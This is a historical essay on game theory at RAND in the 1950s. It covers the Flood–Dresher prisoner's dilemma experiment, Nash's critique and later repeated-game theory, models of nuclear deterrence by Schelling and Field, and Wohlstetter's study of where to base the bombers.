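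If the game has no known last round, the strategies are an exact equilibrium, provided that the game is likely enough to continue. Suppose each round is followed by another with probability d. If both men keep cooperating, Alchian expects to earn ½/(1 − d) cents. If he defects, he gets 1 cent once and nothing afterwards, so cooperating is at least as good for him when d is ½ or more. Williams expects 1/(1 − d) cents from cooperating and 2 + ½d/(1 − d) cents from defecting, so cooperating is at least as good for him when d is ⅔ or more. Cooperation can therefore last between two selfish players even if the game averages only three rounds.

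### Reasoning from the last round

Alchian and Williams knew that round 100 was the last. Both wrote comments about the approaching end and saw that a defection in that round could not be punished. This is the first step of *backward induction*, which means working out the last move first and then reasoning back to the beginning.

Round 100 is an ordinary prisoner's dilemma with nothing after it, so both players will defect whatever has happened before. Nothing they do in round 99 can then affect round 100, so they have no reason to cooperate in round 99 and will defect then too. The same reasoning applies to round 98, and so on back to round 1. The argument works for any fixed number of rounds that both players know. Nash accepted it, writing that, strictly speaking, the only equilibrium was still for both men to defect every time.

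The conclusion is weaker than for a single round because, as Roth points out, constant defection is no longer dominant. If Williams cooperates only until Alchian defects, Alchian earns 1 cent in total by always defecting and 50½ cents by waiting until round 100 to defect. Whether defecting from the start pays more therefore depends on how the other player responds.

The backward induction argument also has a gap. If Williams cooperates in round 1, which the argument rules out, Alchian learns that at least one step of it does not describe Williams, so he has reason to doubt its predictions for rounds 99 and 100. *King of the Hill* (2016), a paper on whether people use backward induction, notes that theorists can close such gaps only with strong assumptions about how players revise their beliefs after a surprise.

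Nash had a more practical reason to expect cooperation. He thought a hundred rounds were too many for anyone to reason through the "Hangman's Paradox". In that puzzle, a judge tells a prisoner that he will hang next week on a day he does not expect. The prisoner rules out the last day, since by then he would expect it, then the day before for the same reason, and so on back to Monday. He concludes he is safe, and the hangman surprises him on Wednesday. Nash thought it "fairly clear" that players would behave roughly as if the end were unknown, "with a little flurry of aggressiveness at the end".

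The log fits this well. Both men cooperated from round 83 to round 98, and Alchian defected in round 99. According to the Stanford page, both men defected in the final round, but a reader who commented on Yudkowsky's essay says Williams cooperated.

### How much of the objection holds

Nash's criticism of the design was right. One session with one pair of players is a single observation of a long game, and it can't show how people would behave if they met only once. He suggested changing partners between rounds and hiding all choices until the end, and predicted quite different results. Later experiments support him. In *A Continuous Dilemma*, a study of the game played over 60 seconds, pairs who could change their moves at any moment typically cooperated about 90 per cent of the time. Pairs with only eight chances to move cooperated less than half as much, and strangers who played once hardly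 ever cooperated.

Nash was less successful in defending the theory. The equilibrium for a game of exactly a hundred rounds is constant defection, which is not how the two men played. To explain this, Nash used the equilibrium of a different game, one with no known end, on the ground that people would not reason all the way back from round 100. That is a sensible claim about psychology, but it was not part of his theory. He also remarked on how "inefficient" the players had been and said that one would have thought them "more rational". But if they had been rational in the sense of playing the game's strict equilibrium, they would have made less than half as much money.

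Flood and Dresher wrote that they were glad to have the comments but would not change their interpretation. Their case was also thin, since it rested on one pair of players who knew the experimenters and probably each other. According to a story reprinted by Econlib (2013), the players' behaviour upset Nash so much that he turned away from game theory. This is hearsay and hard to believe, since by 1952 he was helping to run experiments at RAND.

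### Flood's other experiments

The session was one of six experiments and analyses that Flood (1958) reported in *Some Experimental Games*, on how people play games and bargain when their interests are only partly opposed. In another, he worked out a fair division of five parcels of goods among five people who valued them differently, and looked at what happened if some of them formed a coalition. He found that people bargained badly when it was hard for them to judge what an outcome was worth. He also found some sign that people who play the same game repeatedly start near an equilibrium and then look for a better one.

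Flood's main proposal was a "split-the-difference principle". Suppose a man would sell his used car for $400 or more and a buyer would pay up to $500. The game theory of the time implied only that the price would fall somewhere between the two figures. Flood's rule puts it at $450. He thought the rule worked satisfactorily in his experiments, and he and Dresher believed it would describe games like Alchian and Williams's better than the equilibrium did.

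The rule of splitting the difference doesn't fit Alchian and Williams's session closely. Constant cooperation would have earned each man 50 cents more than constant defection, an even split of the extra dollar. They gained only 55 cents between them, and Alchian got 40 of them. The rule works only if both sides agree on the starting point from which gains are measured. In a car sale, the two reserve prices determine that point, but Alchian and Williams were fighting over it.

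By the end of 1952 Flood had turned to how people learn. *On Game-Learning Theory and Some Decision-Making Experiments* (Flood, 1952) describes an experiment in which three people played small zero-sum games against a "stat-rat", without being told the payoffs. The stat-rat was a formula that changed the odds of each move after a reward or a punishment, with numbers estimated from experiments on real rats. It won two of the matches, by 13 to 6 and 20 to 5, and drew the third. Flood considered this too little data for any conclusion.

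His opening remarks were more telling. He wrote that a real situation was usually "much too complicated" to describe as a formal game, and that for the few exceptions it was almost always impractical to gather the data or do the calculations. He was still working on games at RAND when he wrote this, twelve years before Dalkey gave his similar verdict on the military games.

### Bargaining among several players

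In 1952 the Ford Foundation and the University of Michigan sponsored a conference on experiments on decision-making, held in Santa Monica so that RAND's game theorists could attend. A conference paper by Gerhard Kalisch, John Milnor, Nash and E. D. Nering, published in 1954, described a small experiment with games of several players, a type of game that Williams left out of his primer.

The experimenters simplified the bargaining so that a theory could cover it, explaining that nobody could yet construct a theory of unrestricted negotiation. Players did not know who their opponents were and had only a few kinds of move, such as making, accepting or declining a bid. They took home money in proportion to their winnings.

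According to Roth, the results gave mixed support to the theories. The paper ended with two pieces of advice for future experimenters. The first was not to have the same people play together repeatedly, since they tend to treat a series of games as one more complicated game. Nash, who helped write the paper, had raised the same objection to Flood and Dresher. The second was to avoid symmetrical games, because players in similar positions often just divided the winnings equally, which seemed fair to them, and the experimenters learned little about competition.

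Equal division was a serious difficulty for the theory. The experimenters had paid their subjects so that they would care about money, but the subjects seemed to care about fairness as well. Roth reads the paper's advice to mean that in such cases people may not be playing the game the experimenter designed. A few years later the strategist Thomas Schelling, who ran his own experiments on coordination, suggested that people choose an equal split because it stands out.

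The experiment made its designers doubt the theory, according to a passage from Nash's biography *A Beautiful Mind*, reproduced in *Milnor, Nash, and Game Theory at RAND* (2015). Milnor, a young mathematician, stayed on as a RAND consultant for another decade but lost interest in mathematical models of social behaviour. He thought the assumption of strong rationality was fatal to them. Decades later, after Nash won his Nobel prize, Milnor wrote that "no simple mathematical theory can provide a complete answer", because so much may depend on the players' psychology and how they interact. Roth's account of the results is milder than the biography's, but in both the data settled little.

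### Why laboratories disagreed

Other researchers soon studied the prisoner's dilemma and disagreed about how much people cooperate. In a 1957 textbook, R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa conjectured that reasonable people would cooperate if they played the game repeatedly. Raiffa had run a similar experiment in 1950 but never published it. Several later experiments found little cooperation, and the researchers concluded that the conjecture had no support.

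*An Empirical Description of the Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Lave 1960), a RAND paper by the economist Lester Lave, presented experiments that produced more cooperation. Lave traced the discrepancy to differences in technique, which arose from the different interests of economists and psychologists. The amount of money, for example, can matter. The experimenters who followed Flood paid their subjects, as he had, but some came to suspect that very small payments had much the same effect as imaginary ones. Alchian and Williams played for a cent or two per round, and at those stakes a player might well give up some money for the pleasure of punishing an opponent who had behaved badly.

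Martin Shubik, one of RAND's early game theorists, later had a class of Yale seniors play six simple games and compared the results with four theories of how they would play. *Some Experimental Non-Zero Sum Games with Lack of Information About the Rules* reported that the results seemed to lend weight to the non-cooperative equilibrium, the kind Nash had defined. Unlike Alchian and Williams, the students didn't fully know the rules of their games. These experiments suggest that no single rule, whether equilibrium or cooperation, predicts behaviour until one knows who is playing, for how long, for how much and with what information.

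### What happened to the findings

RAND issued Flood's results as an internal memorandum in June 1952, and a journal published them in 1958, when he was at the University of Michigan. Lave's study came out in a RAND series for work that staff usually did in their own time. Roth traces the experiment's influence on economics and psychology, and on the use of the game as a metaphor for arms races, but mentions no military study at RAND that used the result.

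According to William Poundstone, whom the Stanford page quotes, Flood and Dresher both expected somebody to "resolve" the dilemma with a better theory of non-zero-sum games, but nobody did. The experiment had exposed a weakness in the existing theory just as RAND's strategists were turning to problems where that weakness mattered, and they had no better theory to use.

Other researchers later explained much of what Alchian and Williams did. In an experiment Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker published in 1986, 35 people played 25 repeated games of ten rounds each, with a new anonymous partner for each game. With experience, they typically cooperated until shortly before the end of a game and then defected. EconPort points out that a simple liking for cooperation can't explain this, since people who cooperated for that reason would have no reason to stop.

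David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson offered a better explanation in 1982 by dropping the assumption that each player is certain what the other wants. In a simplified version with the 1950 payoffs, suppose Alchian thinks that Williams will almost certainly defect in every round, but might instead cooperate until Alchian defects. If Alchian starts by cooperating and Williams defects, Alchian loses 1 cent in the first round and can then defect for the rest of the game. If Williams cooperates, Alchian can earn about 50 cents over the game. Cooperating is therefore worth the risk if Alchian thinks the chance that Williams will cooperate is about one in fifty or higher.

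Once Alchian is willing to try cooperating, even a selfish Williams has a reason to act like the cooperative kind, since that keeps Alchian cooperating. He gains by dropping the act only near the end, when few rounds are left. This explains a long run of cooperation and a late collapse without assuming that either player is kind or confused. Backward induction therefore fails if there is even a little doubt about the other player.

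Other work found that playing roughly as Williams did often works well. The political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit computer programs that would play 200 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against one another. Fourteen entered, and the simplest program, Tit for Tat, submitted by the mathematical psychologist Anatol Rapoport, had the highest average score. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other program's previous move.

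The theory of repeated games explains how selfish players can cooperate, but it allows far too many equilibria. With a 99 per cent chance of another round, constant cooperation between Alchian and Williams is an equilibrium if each man threatens to defect for ever after any departure from it. Constant defection is also an equilibrium, and so, with the same threat, is an arrangement in which Alchian defects every fifth round and Williams keeps cooperating. The theory does not determine which equilibrium two players will reach, and Alchian and Williams spent much of their hundred rounds fighting over that.

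## Why did game theory give so little help with nuclear deterrence?

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, and American strategists had to work out how to keep it from using one. Deterrence means persuading an enemy that he would lose more than he could gain by attacking. Each side's best policy depends on what it expects the other to do, so deterrence is the kind of problem game theory deals with, but RAND's game theorists hardly worked on it. O'Neill (1990), in *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War*, looked for RAND models of nuclear strategy itself, as opposed to battles, and found a small model of surprise attack by Schelling and one borderline case. He calls it a myth that game theory shaped American nuclear strategy, because nearly all the game models of strategy date from the later 1960s, after strategists had settled their main ideas.

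The game theory of the 1950s was also poorly equipped for the problem, as a small example shows.

### A war that both sides lose

Suppose two countries, A and B, each choose once between waiting and striking. Losses run from 0, for peace, to 100, for a country that waits while the other strikes. A country that strikes first destroys most of the enemy's bombers on the ground and loses only 10. If both strike, each loses 90. The numbers are invented. A's loss comes first in each cell:

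| | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 0, 0 | 100, 10 |
| **A strikes** | 10, 100 | 90, 90 |

The minimax theorem doesn't apply to nuclear deterrence because the game isn't zero-sum: both countries lose less in peace than in any war. Schelling wrote in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that enemies' interests are completely opposed only in a war of extermination. If they have any chance of avoiding a war or limiting its damage, they share an interest in doing so. He compared war with a labour dispute, in which a successful strike may be one that never takes place.

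The idea that a conflict could be non-zero-sum was less obvious at the time than it sounds now. John Strachey, a former defence minister in Britain's post-war Labour government, told Schelling that he had not understood this until he read the book. He had thought of conflict and common interest as separate things that might exist side by side.

Some officers did think of victory in purely relative terms. *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn't Occur* (Field 2014) retells a 1961 exchange between General Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, and the strategist William Kaufmann. Power said that if two Americans and one Russian were alive at the end of the war, "we win", and Kaufmann replied that they had better be a man and a woman.

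The game does become zero-sum if each side counts only the difference between its losses and the other's. A is 90 ahead if only A strikes, 90 behind if only B strikes, and level if both or neither strike. Striking is dominant, and the minimax solution is for both to strike. This holds even if a lone attacker loses 95 and its victim 100, because the attacker still finishes 5 ahead.

Even when each side counts only its own losses, a player who wants to minimize its worst possible loss will still strike, because it could lose 100 by waiting but at most 90 by striking. If both players strike, each loses 90 when they could have had peace.

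### Two equilibria and no way to choose

Nash's equilibrium does apply to this game, but the game has two equilibria, one in which both countries wait and one in which both strike. If B waits, A loses nothing by waiting and 10 by striking. If B strikes, A loses 100 by waiting and 90 by striking. Each country does best to wait if the other waits and to strike if the other strikes, which makes this an *assurance game*.

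Peace is better for both, but A will wait only if it is confident enough that B will wait too. Let p be the probability A assigns to B striking. A then expects to lose 100p by waiting and 10(1 − p) + 90p = 10 + 80p by striking, so waiting is better if p is below 1/2. B has to make the same calculation about A, and each knows that the other is making it.

Game theorists had hoped to avoid such guesses. In a zero-sum game, an analyst can work out from the payoffs alone how a competent enemy should play. When a game has two equilibria, he can't, so he has to assume a value for p, and the problem becomes one of decision theory. O'Neill observes that early work on deterrence by the RAND analyst Daniel Ellsberg and the political scientist Glenn Snyder took this form. They drew up payoff tables, assumed probabilities for the enemy's moves and calculated the best reply, a method mathematicians had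 known for centuries.

Strategists also compared nuclear crises to chicken, a dare in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Each driver does best to hold his course if the other will swerve, and to swerve if the other won't, so the game has one equilibrium in which the first driver swerves and another in which the second does. Zagare and Slantchev explain that in a zero-sum game, all equilibria give the same payoffs, and it does no harm if the players have different ones in mind. In chicken, however, each driver prefers the equilibrium in which the other swerves, and if both play for the one they prefer, they crash.

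Chicken also explained the Cold War poorly. Both drivers swerving is not an equilibrium, so the game couldn't explain why both superpowers had held back. In the 1950s the comparison was only a figure of speech, which the philosopher Bertrand Russell applied to the arms race in 1957. According to O'Neill, the game's payoff table first appeared in 1965, in the work of the psychologist Anatol Rapoport.

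### One number can decide the advice

A government that thinks war is inevitable will count waiting as a loss too, because waiting only postpones the war and may let the enemy choose the moment. Suppose both governments put this loss at 20 and leave the other numbers alone:

| | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 20, 20 | 100, 10 |
| **A strikes** | 10, 100 | 90, 90 |

If B waits, A now loses 20 by waiting and 10 by striking. If B strikes, A loses 100 by waiting and 90 by striking, as before. Each country does better by striking whatever the other does, so both strike and lose 90, though they would have lost only 20 if both had waited. Changing one cell of the table has turned the assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, the game that Flood and Dresher tested.

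A loss of 20 from waiting is low if war is sure to come. A government would reach that figure by assuming a one-in-five chance that the enemy will strike first later, causing a loss of 100, and that striking now would remove the danger. The advice changes from waiting to striking when the loss from waiting passes 10, so a chance of just over one in ten is enough. Smaller losses also make waiting harder to justify. With no loss from waiting, A should wait if the chance that B will strike is below one half. That limit falls to one third with a loss of 5 and to one in eleven with a loss of 9.

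Nobody could measure this number, and some very able people got it badly wrong. Field recalls that in 1960 the novelist C. P. Snow said on the front page of the *New York Times* that without massive disarmament, a thermonuclear war within ten years was a "mathematical certainty". Schelling later said nobody at the time had thought this exaggerated. A planner who put Snow's forecast into the table would have concluded that the United States should attack.

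The losses from fighting were just as uncertain. The American war plan that took effect in April 1961 included a full pre-emptive strike that would kill an estimated 285 million Russians and Chinese. That figure left out Eastern Europe and deaths from fire or radiation. A more comprehensive estimate was closer to a billion. Later that year, during the Berlin crisis, Carl Kaysen, an adviser to President Kennedy, worked out a much smaller first strike on Soviet forces. He estimated that 5 to 13 million Americans might die.

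Basic estimates of the enemy's strength could also change within a year. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, but in September 1961 American intelligence concluded that the Soviets had only four operational intercontinental missiles. Experience was no guide either. When a general questioned the expertise of Alain Enthoven, a civilian analyst, Enthoven replied that he had fought as many nuclear wars as the general.

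This problem was milder in the duel models, where a wrong estimate only lowered a pilot's chance of winning. In the nuclear game, a government that estimates the loss from waiting at 11 instead of 9 may start a war.

### Von Neumann and preventive war

Von Neumann, the founder of game theory, is reputed to have made the best-known call for an attack on the Soviet Union. *Passing of a Great Mind* (Blair, 1957), an obituary in *Life* magazine, describes him as one of the few scientists to advocate preventive war and dates his most famous remark to 1950: "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" If someone proposed five o'clock that day, he would answer that one o'clock was better.

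The evidence for these words is thin. Blair published them after von Neumann's death, about seven years after the date he gives for them, and does not identify the occasion or anyone who heard them. Later retellings altered them. A book review in the Los Angeles Times (1992) shortened the remark and claimed that RAND's game theorists had urged both Truman and Eisenhower to bomb the Soviet Union.

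The substance is more believable than the wording. Blair also reports that after the Second World War von Neumann wanted the United States to build more powerful atomic weapons and use them before the Soviets had any. In a 1951 letter quoted by Field, von Neumann wrote that the conflict with the Soviet Union would "very probably" end in total war. But he concluded there that the country should arm as fast as possible, which falls short of calling for an attack.

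Game theory probably did not lead von Neumann to this view. According to Blair, his reasons were political. Von Neumann thought that the world had become too small for independent nations, that world government was inevitable, and that it could never come about while Soviet communism dominated half the globe. Field claims that von Neumann saw the standoff as a prisoner's dilemma in which attack was the only rational choice. But if Blair is right about the date, von Neumann wanted to use the bomb several years before Flood and Dresher devised that game. O'Neill, relying on the physicist Herbert York, writes that von Neumann avoided the concepts of game theory when thinking about international affairs.

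The example does show how someone with von Neumann's beliefs would reach his conclusion. Anyone who is sure that war is coming will put a high loss on waiting, which makes striking the dominant choice. The philosopher Hilary Putnam recalled that von Neumann, near the end of his life, was "absolutely certain" both that there would be a nuclear war and that everyone would die in it. The first belief gives a country a reason to strike early, but if everyone will die whoever starts the war, striking early gains nothing.

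Many people who wanted a preventive war did not rely on game theory. The advocates Field lists include Leslie Groves, the general who had run the atomic bomb project, a secretary of the navy who in 1950 called on America to become an "aggressor for peace", and RAND's John Williams. In May 1954 a study group of the Joint Chiefs of Staff proposed that the country consider deliberately bringing on a war. Eisenhower refused, and that autumn he approved a policy paper that rejected preventive war. In a Gallup poll in September 1954, 13 per cent of Americans favoured going to war while the United States still had the advantage in nuclear weapons.

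### Field's argument

Game theory's advice depended on numbers nobody had, but Field, an economist at Santa Clara University, sees a further problem. He argues that under its usual assumptions, the theory gives a clear answer that turned out to be wrong. It assumes that players reason correctly and are *self-regarding*, meaning that they care only about their own material interests. If a surprise attack might destroy the enemy's weapons or his will to fire back, Field argues, two such players are in a prisoner's dilemma that they may play only once, because one of them may not survive the first round. They therefore can't escape it in the way Nash described, where the prospect of later rounds makes cooperation worthwhile.

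Each side should therefore attack, and it matters little which is stronger. The stronger side can finish off its enemy, while the weaker side should use its bombs before it loses them. Deterrence instead requires each side to hold back at first and to retaliate if the other attacks. Field thinks a self-regarding player would do neither. He asks the reader to imagine an American submarine commander who learns that a Soviet attack has destroyed New York, Chicago and Los Angeles. Firing his missiles would kill thirty million people and gain nothing for his country.

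Since neither superpower attacked, Field concludes that their leaders were not self-regarding. He believes evolution has given most people an inhibition against striking first and an urge to punish those who do, and that deterrence depends on both. His best evidence is from 1961, when the Soviet missile force was weak and conditions for an American first strike were better than at any time since the late 1940s. The government turned down Kaysen's plan for such a strike, even as a contingency. That September Schelling ran war games with American officials and strategists playing both sides, and he could not get either team to use nuclear weapons, however hard he provoked them.

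This evidence fits a simpler explanation as well as it fits Field's. A chance of disarming the enemy doesn't by itself create a prisoner's dilemma, because striking is dominant only if a government expects to lose more by waiting than by striking first. Kaysen's plan risked millions of American deaths, and he warned that a few surviving Soviet weapons could virtually wipe out New York and Chicago. A president who cared only about American lives would have refused it unless he thought waiting would probably kill even more Americans. The refusals of 1961 are what we would expect from self-regarding players in an assurance game. Field acknowledges in a note that the standoff may not have been a prisoner's dilemma and says he accepts the comparison as a metaphor, but his conclusion that deterrence needed irrational restraint depends on that comparison.

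### Would the victim fire back?

A *secure second strike* is a nuclear force that can retaliate even after the enemy has attacked first, such as missiles on submarines that the enemy can't find. The US Navy first deployed such missiles in 1960. Suppose both countries have them, so that a country that strikes first now loses 95 instead of 10. Both governments are still pessimistic and put the loss from waiting at 20:

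| | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 20, 20 | 100, 95 |
| **A strikes** | 95, 100 | 90, 90 |

If B waits, A loses 20 by waiting and 95 by striking, so waiting is again the best reply to waiting. Mutual attack is still an equilibrium, because A should strike if it is sure that B will. But A should now wait unless it thinks the chance that B will strike is above 15 in 17, or about 88 per cent. With vulnerable forces and the same pessimism, A should have struck whatever B did. Secure forces therefore turn the prisoner's dilemma back into an assurance game, in which waiting can be the best choice even for a side that thinks the other will probably strike.

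The political scientist Robert Powell made the general point in 1990 that when both sides have secure forces, it is never rational to launch a nuclear attack first. Field replies that this takes retaliation for granted. The figure of 95 assumes that the victim fires back, but a self-interested victim would not, because revenge can't bring back its cities. If the attacker knows this, it again expects to lose 10 by striking first, however many missiles the victim has left.

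The logic is sound for players who are certain about each other. It has the same form as the backward induction in the hundred-round game between Alchian and Williams, and it fails in a similar way when there is doubt. If the victim retaliates with probability r, a country that strikes first against a waiting enemy expects to lose 10(1 − r) + 95r = 10 + 85r. The expected loss from waiting is 20, so striking is worse if r is above 2/17, or about 12 per cent. To justify an attack, a government would have to be 88 per cent sure that a country whose cities it had just destroyed, and which still had missiles, would decide not to use them. If the expected loss from waiting is zero, any chance of retaliation is enough to deter.

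This answers another of Field's objections, that mutual deterrence requires each side to think itself rational and the other irrational, and that both can't be right. Each side needs only some doubt about what the other would do after an attack. Both could correctly put the chance of retaliation at one in five.

Field is more convincing when he argues that the chance of retaliation depends on anger, standing orders and what an officer does when he has lost contact with his government. None of this follows from the payoffs. A theorist can add a desire for revenge to the payoffs, which makes retaliation rational. O'Neill stresses that game theory doesn't require players to be selfish or states to be the players, since the modeller chooses both. Field replies that a theory that allows every possible motive can't be proved wrong, because some set of motives will fit whatever people do. Either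 way, strategists have to look outside game theory to learn how people behave when their country is under attack.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Schelling's model of surprise attack deals with the suspicion itself. He begins with a man who takes a gun downstairs at night to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave. But the burglar may think that the man is about to shoot, or that the man thinks the burglar is about to shoot, and so on. Schelling wanted to know whether a temptation too small on its own to make either man shoot could grow through this chain of guesses until both fired.

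In Schelling's version, each side gets 1 if neither attacks, 0.5 if it attacks alone, −0.5 if only the other attacks, and 0 if both do. These payoffs make an assurance game. Schelling then adds a probability P, known to both sides, that a side will attack even when it has no good reason to. Its leaders may be irrational, they may want war more than the payoffs suggest, or somebody may launch an attack by mistake.

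Suppose P is 0.2 for each side and both decide to wait. The chance that neither attacks is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Each side is as likely to be the lone attacker as the lone victim, so those two cases cancel out and each side gets 0.64 on average. If one side decides to attack instead, it catches the other waiting 80 per cent of the time and gets 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so both should wait. Now suppose P is 0.8. If both decide to wait, each gets 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, but a side that decides to attack gets 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Attacking is now dominant, so both attack and get 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both would have done better by waiting.

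The general rule comes from comparing the two choices. Write h for the payoff to a side that attacks alone and −h for the payoff to its victim. A side that waits expects (1 − P) − Ph, and a side that attacks expects (1 − P)h. Waiting is better if

P < 1 − h.

With h = 0.5 the limit is one half. If h is above 1, so that winning a war is worth more than peace, both sides attack however low P is.

In this model the two sides' fears don't feed on each other, though Schelling had expected them to. If P is below the limit for both sides, each can see that the other has no reason to attack, and the chain of guesses adds nothing to the original danger. If P is above the limit for either side, war is certain. For example, if P is 0.8 for the burglar and 0.2 for the man, the man will shoot in self-defence, and the burglar, who knows this, will shoot too.

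Fears do build up if people act from nervousness instead of calculation. The man's fear makes him more likely to fire, the burglar sees this and becomes more frightened, and that frightens the man further. Schelling found that an imperfect warning system can have the same effect on perfectly rational governments. Radar may miss an attack or mistake seagulls for bombers. A government that grows more afraid of an attack will tell its officers to act on weaker evidence, which makes a launch on a false alarm more likely. The other side then has more to fear and usually does the same.

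Each side's adjustment is sensible alone, but the two adjustments together leave both sides worse off. Suppose the two sides have identical warning systems and the same chance of attacking irrationally. Each is then as likely to surprise the other as to be surprised, so those terms cancel, and each side's average payoff is (1 − P)², where P now includes attacks on false alarms. This payoff is highest when there are no false alarms. If the two sides had to have identical systems and could make an enforceable agreement, they would do best to have no warning systems.

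The model also implies that a country can gain by weakening its own ability to surprise its enemy. If an attack achieves surprise only with probability Q, the limit on P becomes 1 − Qh. With h = 0.5, cutting Q from 1 to 0.4 raises the limit from 0.5 to 0.8, so peace can hold despite a much larger chance of irrational attack. Schelling concluded that a country should be willing to pay for improvements to its enemy's warning system. He compared the two countries to business partners who don't trust each other and keep separate padlocks on a shared vault, where one partner should buy the other a padlock if he can't afford it.

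This advice is surprising, and a general could follow it without knowing P or h, since less surprise makes peace safer whatever their values are. It is probably formal game theory's most useful contribution to nuclear strategy in this period. O'Neill notes that the model was elementary and that no other author developed it for many years. Critics accuse game models of international politics of assuming too much rationality, and he finds it ironic that the first significant one was about two sides who each fear that the other will attack irrationally.

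## What did RAND's analysts use instead?

The Air Force had to decide which bombers to buy, where to base them and how to defend them, whatever anyone concluded about the logic of surprise attack. These decisions depended partly on facts that engineers and economists could estimate, such as a bomber's range and a tanker's cost, and RAND's analysts built systems analysis around such facts. To study how people would behave in a crisis, they often had colleagues act one out.

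### Paxson's bombing study

Edwin Paxson, a RAND mathematician, led *Strategic Bombing Systems Analysis* (1950), which gave systems analysis its name. James Digby, who spent 40 years at RAND, recalls in RAND's anniversary volume that Paxson wanted to analyse an air campaign against the Soviet Union, using his colleagues' work on targets, morale, aircraft design and future weapons. Wartime operations researchers had mostly looked for better ways to use the planes they had, but Paxson wanted to work out both the best force to build and the best way to use it, which meant varying many things at once.

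Paxson's advice on decoys illustrates why he wanted to study the parts together. According to INFORMS, he recommended sending decoys to help hide the bombers from the defenders. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Soviet fighters can shoot down 40 aircraft in a raid and can't tell a decoy from a bomber. A force of 100 bombers without decoys loses 40. If 100 decoys fly with it, about half the aircraft shot down are decoys, and the force loses about 20 bombers. The decoys are worth buying if 100 of them cost less than 20 bombers and their crews. An analyst who studied a decoy by itself would miss this benefit, because the decoy carries no bomb.

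Paxson's study needed more computing power than anyone had. This shortage helped persuade RAND to build the JOHNNIAC, a computer based on a design by von Neumann, which was fully working by the middle of 1953. It also encouraged Richard Bellman, who had worked on the duel between a bomber and a fighter, to develop dynamic programming, a way to plan a long series of decisions by solving the last one first. INFORMS lists game theory among the methods that the study stimulated, but RAND's mathematicians had been using it to solve duels since at least 1949. INFORMS lists only effects on RAND's own tools, and none on bombers or war plans.

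In 1949 RAND began a second large study, on defending the United States against air attack. Its leader, Ed Barlow, who had designed radar, drew a flow chart of the problem and gave each box to an expert. The boxes covered the Soviet threat, fighters, radar, anti-aircraft guns and more than a dozen other subjects. Digby thinks the important part was that Barlow's team looked at what would happen under a range of circumstances and assumptions. This matters because a plan that is best only when every estimate is right is of little use.

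### Where to put the bombers

In 1951 the Air Force asked RAND to help choose sites for new overseas bomber bases. RAND analyst Carl Builder writes in the anniversary volume that the Air Force expected a list of sites that would make its bombers most effective in a first strike. Its planners assumed they would have enough warning to launch before Soviet bombs fell.

Albert Wohlstetter, who led the work, changed the question to what the whole force would cost, and how much it could destroy, in a war in which the Soviet Union attacked the bombers too (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases*, 1954). The Air Force planned to have about 1,600 B-47 bombers and reconnaissance planes by 1956. A B-47 could reach a target 1,750 nautical miles away and return without refuelling, but the targets in the Soviet industrial heartland were 3,300 to more than 6,000 miles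 from the American bases. The Air Force planned to keep most of the bombers on 30 bases in the United States in peacetime and move them to about 70 bases overseas when war began.

Wohlstetter's team compared four ways to use the same bomber. It could operate from overseas bases near the Soviet Union, from overseas bases farther back, or from the United States, refuelling either from tanker aircraft in flight or during a brief landing overseas. The distances that mattered for each system were those from the base to the target, to a good place to cross the Soviet defences, to the source of supplies, and to the enemy's bombers.

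Long flights were expensive because tankers need fuel too, and a bomber needed more of them as the distance grew. A B-47 force refuelled in the air cost three times the basic amount at 3,600 miles, five times at 4,200 and ten times at 5,200. A refuelling base on the ground added only about 15 per cent to the three-year cost of a bomber wing. A summer campaign to destroy 80 per cent of a chosen set of industrial targets cost 3.2 times as much with refuelling in the air as with refuelling on the ground, before the team counted any Soviet attack on the bases.

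Operating from bases close to the Soviet Union avoided most of this cost but put the bombers within easy reach of Soviet aircraft. Five-sixths of the planned overseas bases were within 100 miles of the sea, so warning would be too short for the planes to get away. A few atomic bombs could destroy most of the bombers there. Bombers in the United States were also in danger. In a mass attack with 120 bombs, the Air Force could lose 75 to 85 per cent of its medium bombers at home without adequate warning, and less than 20 per cent with it.

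More radar, interceptors and blast shelters at the overseas bases raised the cost of each bomber the Air Force bought by 30 per cent, but cut the cost of each bomber that survived to fight by 35 per cent, so the share of bombers that survived must have doubled (1.30 ÷ 0.65 = 2). But the Soviet Union could cancel these gains by using more bombs against more bases, and bigger bombs against planes parked farther apart. A system in which a bomber spent only two or three hours on an overseas base would be much harder to counter, because Soviet bombs would probably fall on an empty runway.

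The team then tested all four systems against two sizes of Soviet attack on the bases and bombers, and counted the cost of destroying the same set of targets:

| | 30 bombs, 200 Soviet bombers | 120 bombs, 400 Soviet bombers |
|---|---|---|
| **US bases, refuelling on the ground overseas** | Lowest cost | Still the lowest cost |
| **US bases, refuelling in the air** | High | High |
| **Overseas bases near the Soviet Union** | In between | About as high as refuelling in the air |
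| **Overseas bases farther back** | High | Higher still |

Moving the bases part of the way back was the worst choice, because the flights were long enough to need costly refuelling and the bases were still vulnerable to atomic attack.

The Air Force had a serious argument for bases near the enemy, which was that bombers could fly more often from them. RAND's *Campaign Time Pattern, Sortie Rate, and Base Location* quotes General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, who told senators that a plane that had to refuel two or three times in the air could fly two or three missions a month instead of 15 or 20. Most of RAND's formal studies of bombing campaigns had ignored how quickly a campaign would unfold. Wohlstetter and his colleagues answered the argument by assuming that bombers based overseas flew twice as often. Even then, the force that refuelled on the ground destroyed targets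 faster for the same money, because an overseas force had to spend much of its budget on supplies, defences and bombers that never took off.

### What the Air Force did with it

The team briefed its results widely in the Air Staff and at several commands. Builder recalls that many in the Air Force disliked the proposal and that the researchers pressed it aggressively. But in April 1954 Wohlstetter and colleagues wrote that the Air Force had already adopted refuelling bases for some of its medium bombers and was moving closer to the system they preferred. The Air Force had changed its plans partly because the Soviet stockpile was growing, so the study doesn't fully explain the change.

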